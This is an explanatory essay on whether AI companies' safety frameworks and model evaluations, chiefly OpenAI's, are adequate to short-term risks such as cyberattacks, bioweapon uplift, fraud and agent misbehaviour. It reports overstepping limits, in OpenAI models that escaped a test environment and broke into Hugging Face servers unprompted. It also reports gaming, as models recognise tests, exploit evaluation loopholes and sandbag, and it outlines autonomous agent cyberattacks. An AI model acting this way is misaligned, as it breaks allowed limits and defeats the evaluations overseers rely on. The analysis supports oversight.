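# Whether AI companies' near-term risk management is adequate to the short-term risks of advanced AI

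## What the short-term risks are, and what would count as adequate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest as of December 2026. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI systems every week to write software, look things up or talk, and the abilities that make these systems useful can also do harm. The companies that build them manage that harm mostly voluntarily, under their own rules. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey with more than 100 expert contributors, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Whether this risk management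 is adequate depends on the risk and on how much one asks of the companies.

### Five short-term risks

Short-term risks are harms that models already in use or in testing, or their immediate successors, can cause or help to cause.

Cyberattacks are one of the better-documented short-term risks. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code or a browser. In November 2026, Google described a server on which an attacker had set several agents to work together. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the agents compared software from before and after a security update, used the differences to identify the flaw the update fixed, wrote code to exploit that flaw, and could launch it without human intervention. Some of the models ran locally, where no AI company could monitor them.

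Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing harm, compared with other available tools. The FBI warned the same month that ARTEX, a freely available attack tool, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once (ETV Bharat, *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks*, 2026). The uplift looks smaller for the most skilled attackers. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, said in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that AI is still not a better hacker than the best human. That is limited comfort to a hospital or a power company, because an attacker seldom needs to be the best. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five attacks with AI agents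 confirmed by Switzerland succeeded, and that two of the five targeted critical infrastructure.

The concern about biological and chemical weapons rests on tests. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. These inconclusive results fall well short of showing that a novice would succeed. Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to assess how much material barriers still hold back someone who has the instructions.

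Fraud and manipulation are the risks that an ordinary person is most likely to face. Criminals clone voices to defraud and extort people, according to Stanford University's AI100 panel. Infobae summarised the panel's November 2026 report in *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The panel cites FBI figures that put American losses from internet crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and attributes much of the rise to AI. But the total covers all internet crime, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common AI-enabled fraud is, so nobody can say with confidence how much of it is due to AI.

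AI can harm vulnerable users even when no criminal is involved. The Stanford panel describes an experiment in which people who talked with an AI designed to agree with them became less willing to resolve their conflicts and more certain that they were right, and they preferred the flattering answers. The panel also warns about toys and companion chatbots that simulate affection for children, often without the necessary protections. Relatives of chatbot users who died have sued companies.

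The fifth risk is unauthorised action by AI agents. This is a form of misalignment, which means a model behaving in ways its developers or users don't intend. The clearest case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to.

### Where the short term ends

Longer-term risks come from future systems that could act in ways humans can't correct or speed up their own development. The central risk is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

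Whether a risk is short-term depends on the AI systems involved, regardless of the size of the harm. An epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help would be a short-term risk even if it killed millions, because that chatbot might already exist.

Short-term and long-term risks are hardest to separate in the case of agents. The same flaw in training could lead to an agent that breaks out of a test today and a future system that nobody can switch off. The two differ in ability and, above all, in whether people can still stop them. Short-term and long-term risks also overlap in testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In the short term, a company may therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. With a more capable system, the company's main tool could fail when it is needed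 most.

### From training to release

To build a frontier model, developers first collect vast amounts of text, images and other data, and filter it, which can remove some dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from this data over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise those they do not, which can teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it learned to refuse. Before release, the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, and confine agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The company's own framework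 sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it must add stronger safeguards. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often begins before public release. For public release, engineers surround the model with other software, which may include classifiers, separate models that flag or block harmful requests and answers. The company reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, and can monitor what customers do after release.

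A safeguard works only at the stage where it is applied. A classifier on a public chatbot has no effect on a model that employees run without one, and a company can monitor only what happens on its own servers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can be used outside those servers. Their developers cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Outsiders have trouble seeing what happens at the earlier stages. Bengio and colleagues say the public and policymakers know especially little about internally deployed systems. External assessors, outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices, can provide some of the missing information if the company gives them access.

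### Four tests of adequacy

Residual risk is the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place. It is never zero, and the established literature on risk does not require it to be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as eliminating a risk or reducing its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. The paper divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Planning comes first because it includes deciding how much risk is acceptable before anyone knows the results.

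To be adequate, a practice must therefore cover the risk, demonstrably reduce it, leave only an acceptable level of risk, and keep pace with AI capabilities.

A practice can work perfectly and still cover too little of the risk. A company that catches every attacker on its own service doesn't stop attackers who run models locally, as the attacker whose server Google discovered was partly doing. The company can fairly reply that it isn't responsible for other people's models, but the hospital with the unpatched software remains exposed to those attackers. The verdict on one company can therefore differ from the verdict on the industry.

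Demonstrating that a safeguard reduces harm requires comparing the harm with and without it. A count of blocked requests is not enough, because it leaves out how many requests got through and whether people who were refused found the same help elsewhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. It recommends that future standards for frontier AI require explicit assessments of whether existing mitigations are adequate and of the risk that remains after mitigation.

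Acceptability is the hardest of the four to judge, because it depends on the baseline. A company may measure marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what people can already do with search engines and rival models. This is sensible because withholding a model prevents little if an equally capable one is easily available. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, defensible increases can add up to a large one that no company ever had to justify. Measuring absolute risk avoids that problem but holds one company responsible for a danger it cannot remove alone. It also matters who decides, because the company gains from the release while much of the residual risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

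The bodies that write general risk standards update them too slowly for AI. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and most of its AI standards predate general-purpose models. Company frameworks change faster, which is an advantage, but companies also need to keep their evaluations up to date. If newer models recognise tests more often, an evaluation that was reliable last year can produce wrong results this year, even if the test itself hasn't changed.

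### Industries that put a number on it

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on acceptable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one in ten million for those that could kill or seriously injure a few people and one in a hundred thousand for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

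The billion has a traceable origin. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a past record of about four accidents per 10 million flight hours that aircraft systems had caused. The objective was to get below one. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may use up only a hundredth of the allowance:

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

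The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead tied its target to risks that people already face. It holds that, for an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the combined risk of prompt death from the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. The commission adopted this target in a policy statement, which lacks the force of a regulation but went on to influence regulatory decisions.

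AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These define when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection, but not how probable a disaster is allowed to be. People disagree about whether anyone could set a meaningful probability for AI. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because the one-in-a-billion limit covers equipment failures, whereas several of the short-term AI risks involve an intelligent adversary who looks for weak points. Nor does the FAA rely on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and it treats meeting the limit as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the guidance relies on disciplined control of the development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would be worse. An AI company could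 adopt this approach without estimating the probability of a disaster.

### What a quiet record can show

Defenders of current practice can point to the absence, so far, of a catastrophe that AI caused or made possible. How much this is worth is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that catastrophes arrive independently and at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then

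P(no events) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this quiet would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or very nearly 3, and so

λ ≈ 3/T

After three years without an event, the upper bound on the rate is about one event a year. The record cannot exclude a yearly catastrophe at the usual level of confidence, though that does not make one likely. It does count against the claim that the rate is already several a year. Lowering the bound to one event a century would take 300 years without an event. Confirming the aviation limit from experience alone would take three billion uneventful flight hours for each failure condition, which is one reason aircraft makers need analysis as well as a good record.

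Assuming a constant rate is generous to AI. If the underlying rate doubles each year as models improve, and next year's rate is r, then the rates in the three years without an event were r/2, r/4 and r/8, which add up to 0.875r. The upper bound on r from the same record is then 3 ÷ 0.875, or about 3.4 events in the coming year, more than three times the bound under a constant rate.

Smaller and more frequent harms show how quickly past years can stop being a useful guide to risk. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Part of the growth may reflect closer attention, and only 146 of the cases are graded as confirmed. But AI's role in the attacks also changed, which closer attention does not explain as easily. AI carried out attack work itself,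 rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 27 reports from 2024 but in 79 of the 177 from 2026. Someone using the 2024 reports to estimate the danger of such attacks would have found no examples.

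## Written safety frameworks and their danger thresholds

Safety frameworks differ in which dangers they cover, how precisely they define their capability thresholds and who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document from December 2023, sets out who decides what.

OpenAI begins by choosing which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies five research categories that don't yet meet the criteria.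 These include autonomous replication, in which a model survives and copies itself while resisting shutdown, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

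| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
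| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This baseline is fixed, unlike the one for marginal risk, which shifts as rivals release models. A model that gives novices real help therefore counts as High even if several rival chatbots already offer the same help. But OpenAI does take rivals' releases into account later, when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

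A model that OpenAI rates High needs safeguards before release and protection against theft during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The details vary by category. A model rated High for cyber ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, while one rated High for self-improvement needs only security controls.

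When OpenAI wants to release a new frontier model, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers the test scores but isn't bound by them. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts.

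If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, present evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI distinguishes harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model. For malicious users, it can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would stop a user before the harm grew too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model can't carry out the harm on its own, that it reliably follows instructions, or that its environment gives it no means of doing damage.

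The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little power of its own. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can make decisions without it. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that it makes one identifiable person responsible for the outcome. But it leaves the board as the only body in the process that can overrule a CEO determined to release a model. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations, but this helps only if someone with authority acts on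 the reports.

The process is clear, but the standard is much less so. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but attaches no probability to that phrase. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the second version clearly better than the first, citing its more sensible structure and its attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

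### The missing standard for Critical models

In all three tracked categories, the main requirement at the Critical threshold is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard in April 2025. This was defensible, because none of its models had reached the Critical threshold, and rules for unfamiliar abilities could easily have been wrong. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

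OpenAI's first Critical model seems to have arrived before its updated framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to two events: OpenAI had found that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model under the existing framework and discussed the safeguards required at that level. In November, OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

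As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework, but it has described parts of its newer practice elsewhere. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices, which may or may not be the promised rewrite. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes OpenAI's protections, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

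Posts like these can be more current than a framework, but they make it harder for outsiders to know which rules bind the company. Version 2 only partly kept pace with capabilities. Its Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to treat Astra differently, but the framework didn't contain the safeguards that were supposed to follow.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

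OpenAI's latest proposal would change what a threshold measures. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that CEO Sam Altman and President Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on shared thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggest tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A general measure could give warning before anyone has identified a particular danger, and a shared threshold would be harder for one company to loosen by itself. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, so general thresholds could supplement, not replace, the existing ones.

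### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet legal requirements. It serves as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and as the public summary of the one required by the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The two documents overlap, and the company can go further in the Preparedness Framework than the law requires.

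The legal document defines serious harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework. It includes foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which makes its financial threshold more than a hundred times higher.

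The lower legal bar for harm has mostly not lowered capability thresholds. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, tier 2 is defined almost word for word like the High threshold, and tier 3 like Critical. The cyber tiers closely follow the same pattern. A tier 1 model may already give material technical assistance to attackers who use known methods, and such attacks could plausibly cause a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI can still respond to that risk, but the lower legal bar doesn't make a model enter a higher tier any sooner.

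The document adds useful procedures. OpenAI must record why it considers the residual risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Every six months, it must decide whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It must also publish material changes to the framework within 30 days and give its reasons.

OpenAI's framework also covers more risks, but the added areas are less developed. Loss of control has three tiers, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, has no defined tiers. OpenAI considers many manipulation risks better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand.

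### How the companies compare

OpenAI's framework is one of the more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, assessed twelve companies' frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria derived from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identification (finding risks), analysis (deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it), treatment (safeguards) and governance (who decides and who checks). The figures below come from the copy of 30 April 2026 and differ from those in other versions of the paper.

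| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

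Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The scores measure how close each framework comes to a deliberately demanding ideal, so 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has removed a third of the risk. A company that adopted each best practice found in the twelve frameworks would score 54% (bottom row), three times the median. At least one company has already committed to each of these practices, so it is hard to call them unrealistic.

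The companies differ in which dangers they cover. Only Google DeepMind covered all four areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes how a model could bring them about. In one scenario, a model automates an entire attack on the network of a company that has installed every security update and uses multi-factor authentication. Meta and xAI scored highest for this kind of risk modelling, but no company published estimates of how probable or severe its scenarios were.

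xAI's thresholds became less specific over time. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which were missing from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. A reader of the final framework alone would have no way to notice this.

On safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI made the most detailed commitments, while xAI scored only 5%. Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which allow the company to do nothing without breaking its word. Such wording, common among the twelve, lets companies adapt when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment. California law may also encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation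 of its own framework.

Some of the largest gaps are in decision-making. Only Anthropic documented in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many also leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto, though OpenAI makes clear that the CEO decides. These gaps should be easier to close than those in risk analysis, because other industries have long experience with risk officers and auditors, while nobody has comparable experience in estimating the risk from a new AI model.

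Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3, which centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports and drops an earlier pledge to pause development. The new version could score higher or lower.

SaferAI graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company with a thin framework could score badly despite strong internal practices, and a company could score well by making detailed promises that it ignored. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The criteria also measure whether a commitment exists rather than whether it is good, so a company could earn points for a threshold far too high to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and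 colleagues disclose this involvement and publish their reasoning for every score.

Companies' past conduct gives some reason for caution about relying on their promises. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Weak protection against theft undermines the rest of a framework, because someone who steals a model can run it without the company's monitoring.

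### What the frameworks leave out

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and dropped it from the second. A model would have reached the old Critical threshold if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The company argues that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content came from, and don't meet its definition of severe harm.

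Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects this argument. He accepts that society must do part of the work but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from doing its share. He also consulted o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and its output recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. This is weak evidence, since models can often produce a case for either side. Stelling and colleagues' criticism is more damaging. They observe that OpenAI lists five criteria for tracking a danger but doesn't explain how the excluded dangers fail to meet them.

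Later evidence has weakened some of the possible explanations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion can therefore be measured, and AI can be better at it than skilled people. An experiment on donations can't settle whether AI persuasion could cause severe harm in OpenAI's sense. But OpenAI created its research categories for dangers that don't yet meet all the criteria, and persuasion seems a natural candidate.

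Everyday harm to users is missing for a related reason. If a chatbot gravely harmed one in 100,000 of its 300 million users, that would be 3,000 people, enough to count as severe. But the cases would occur one at a time, and the company could change the model after the first few, so the danger would probably fail the requirement that severe harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud losses are too small to qualify. Even if AI were responsible for all of the almost $21 billion that Americans lost to internet crime in 2025, the total would be far below the threshold of hundreds of billions.

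OpenAI replies that its other safety work covers many less severe harms and that a high bar keeps attention on the worst. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but a danger outside the framework has no threshold and no Safeguards Report, so nothing in the framework would automatically delay a release that was bad for ordinary users.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a category or threshold for military use. The Preparedness Framework mentions military systems only as possible targets for hackers. The omission follows from how OpenAI divides its safeguards into those against malicious users and those against misaligned models. An army that uses a model under contract would normally count as a trusted customer, and the model might be doing what its developer intended. Governments arguably should set the limits here, and companies can restrict military use through contracts and usage policies.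 Military use also wasn't among the four areas that SaferAI looked for.

Companies also do little to identify new kinds of risk. Every company scored 10% or less on having a process for this, so a framework can appear complete and still miss a serious new risk.

Some companies have no framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI developers promised to publish one, but according to Stelling and colleagues, six hadn't done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise and haven't published frameworks either. Several of these companies release open-weight models, and better frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't reduce the risk from those models.

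### Whether the thresholds should be numerical

Unlike aviation regulators, AI companies generally set no maximum probability of disaster. A numerical limit needs both a level of harm and a maximum probability. OpenAI defines how bad a severe harm is, and for its legal framework it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But neither its safety framework nor its legal framework includes these estimates or the highest probability that the company would accept.

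Stelling and colleagues argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies a limit on the risk it will tolerate, even if the company never states one. Stating the limit lets outsiders dispute it and notice if the company later relaxes it. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, has a narrower objection: the frameworks never estimate the chance of missing a danger. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and m the probability that the tests miss it. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the probability that a model which passes is dangerous after all is

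P(dangerous | passed) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability. If the tests miss the ability one time in ten, a model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of having it. If they miss it half the time, the chance is 11%. A pass looks the same in both cases, so the company can't know how reassuring it is without some idea of how often the tests miss the ability.

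OpenAI recognises the problem and aims for tests with high recall, which catch a large share of the models that have crossed a threshold, but it sets no target for recall. It also treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. These precautions should reduce the number of missed dangers, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

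Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues that the fastest way to get good rules is to adopt imperfect ones early and improve them through use. Waiting for a defensible probability could mean having no rules while models become more capable, and a poorly grounded number could create false confidence. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

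The record so far partly supports Karnofsky. OpenAI's second framework improved on its first, and voluntary frameworks have become a basis for law in California and the EU. But revision can also weaken a framework. xAI's thresholds disappeared, and Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened without a clear justification. Improvement through use also depends on mistakes becoming visible while they are still small. This works reasonably well for jailbreaks, which users find all the time, but badly for a missed biological threshold, because the first visible sign could be an attack.

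The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain. This is partly because many companies don't explicitly connect the capabilities they measure to real-world harm, as the 2025 edition noted. Without that connection, even a perfectly accurate test can't establish how much danger a release creates.

MIRI's objection is easier to meet than the demand for a full estimate of risk, because a company can measure a miss rate without predicting a catastrophe. OpenAI already lists a suitable method for the monitors that watch its agents, in which testers train an agent to misbehave and check how reliably the monitors catch it. A company could check its capability tests in a similar way by giving its evaluators models with a known dangerous skill, including some trained to hide it, and publishing how many the evaluators failed to identify.

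## Testing whether a model is dangerous

A capability threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. Evaluators cannot give a model to a would-be attacker to see what happens, so they test abilities that an attack would require and judge what the results imply about a real attack.

### From a harm scenario to a verdict

Evaluators start with a harm scenario and look for its bottlenecks, the steps at which most attempts would fail. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scenario behind the High biological threshold is a novice trying to make a known pathogen. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles, especially the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work. For one set, scientists wrote out procedures they had used, added realistic mistakes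 and described the failed results. Astra had to work out what had gone wrong.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low test score may reflect refusals rather than ignorance. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on the score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, leaves refused questions out. For the most sensitive tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. Evaluators give the model tools such as web search, a programming environment or specialised scientific software when the task calls for them.

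AI companies then compare the model's score with a threshold. For three of the four biology tests, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reach. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question were submitted.

| Biology test | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
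|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra reaches the threshold on tacit knowledge depends on how refusals are scored. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Astra falls below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and is well above it if they count as correct. Excluding refusals, it scores 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

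The last step is to judge what the results mean. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be useful. A model that beats most specialists at written questions also might not be able to guide a novice through the work.

Thresholds for Critical biological ability are closer to guesswork, because there is no obvious human score to compare with. In one test, Astra had to predict how well variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.6. OpenAI calls this threshold preliminary. It set the thresholds for three newer tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical for biology.

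### When a company cannot rule out danger

OpenAI treated Astra as High for biology as a precaution. This is known as "cannot rule out" reasoning, in which a company applies safeguards because it hasn't excluded the danger, without waiting to demonstrate it.

The logic is easiest to see as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of applying them. Safeguards are worthwhile when

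pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H

If a precaution would prevent harm a thousand times greater than its cost, it is worth taking when the probability of that harm is just over 0.1%. An inconclusive test can easily leave that much doubt, so it makes sense to take precautions after one.

But "cannot rule out" covers everything from a remote possibility to near certainty. Two models can get the same label although one is far more dangerous, and the label becomes less informative as more models receive it. The label also weakens the incentive to investigate, because a company that has already applied its High safeguards gains little from an expensive trial that might show they were necessary, although the result would help it decide how strong those safeguards should be.

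The reasoning also depends on having suitable safeguards. OpenAI had a standard and experience with earlier models for High biological capability, but had neither for Critical cyber capability when it found that it couldn't rule it out.

### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. Evaluators had obtained the relevant results over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It tightened security and paused non-compliant internal work on Astra while testing continued.

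Some of the evidence that followed was weaker than it looks from the scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, and Astra could have learned about these in training. On one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

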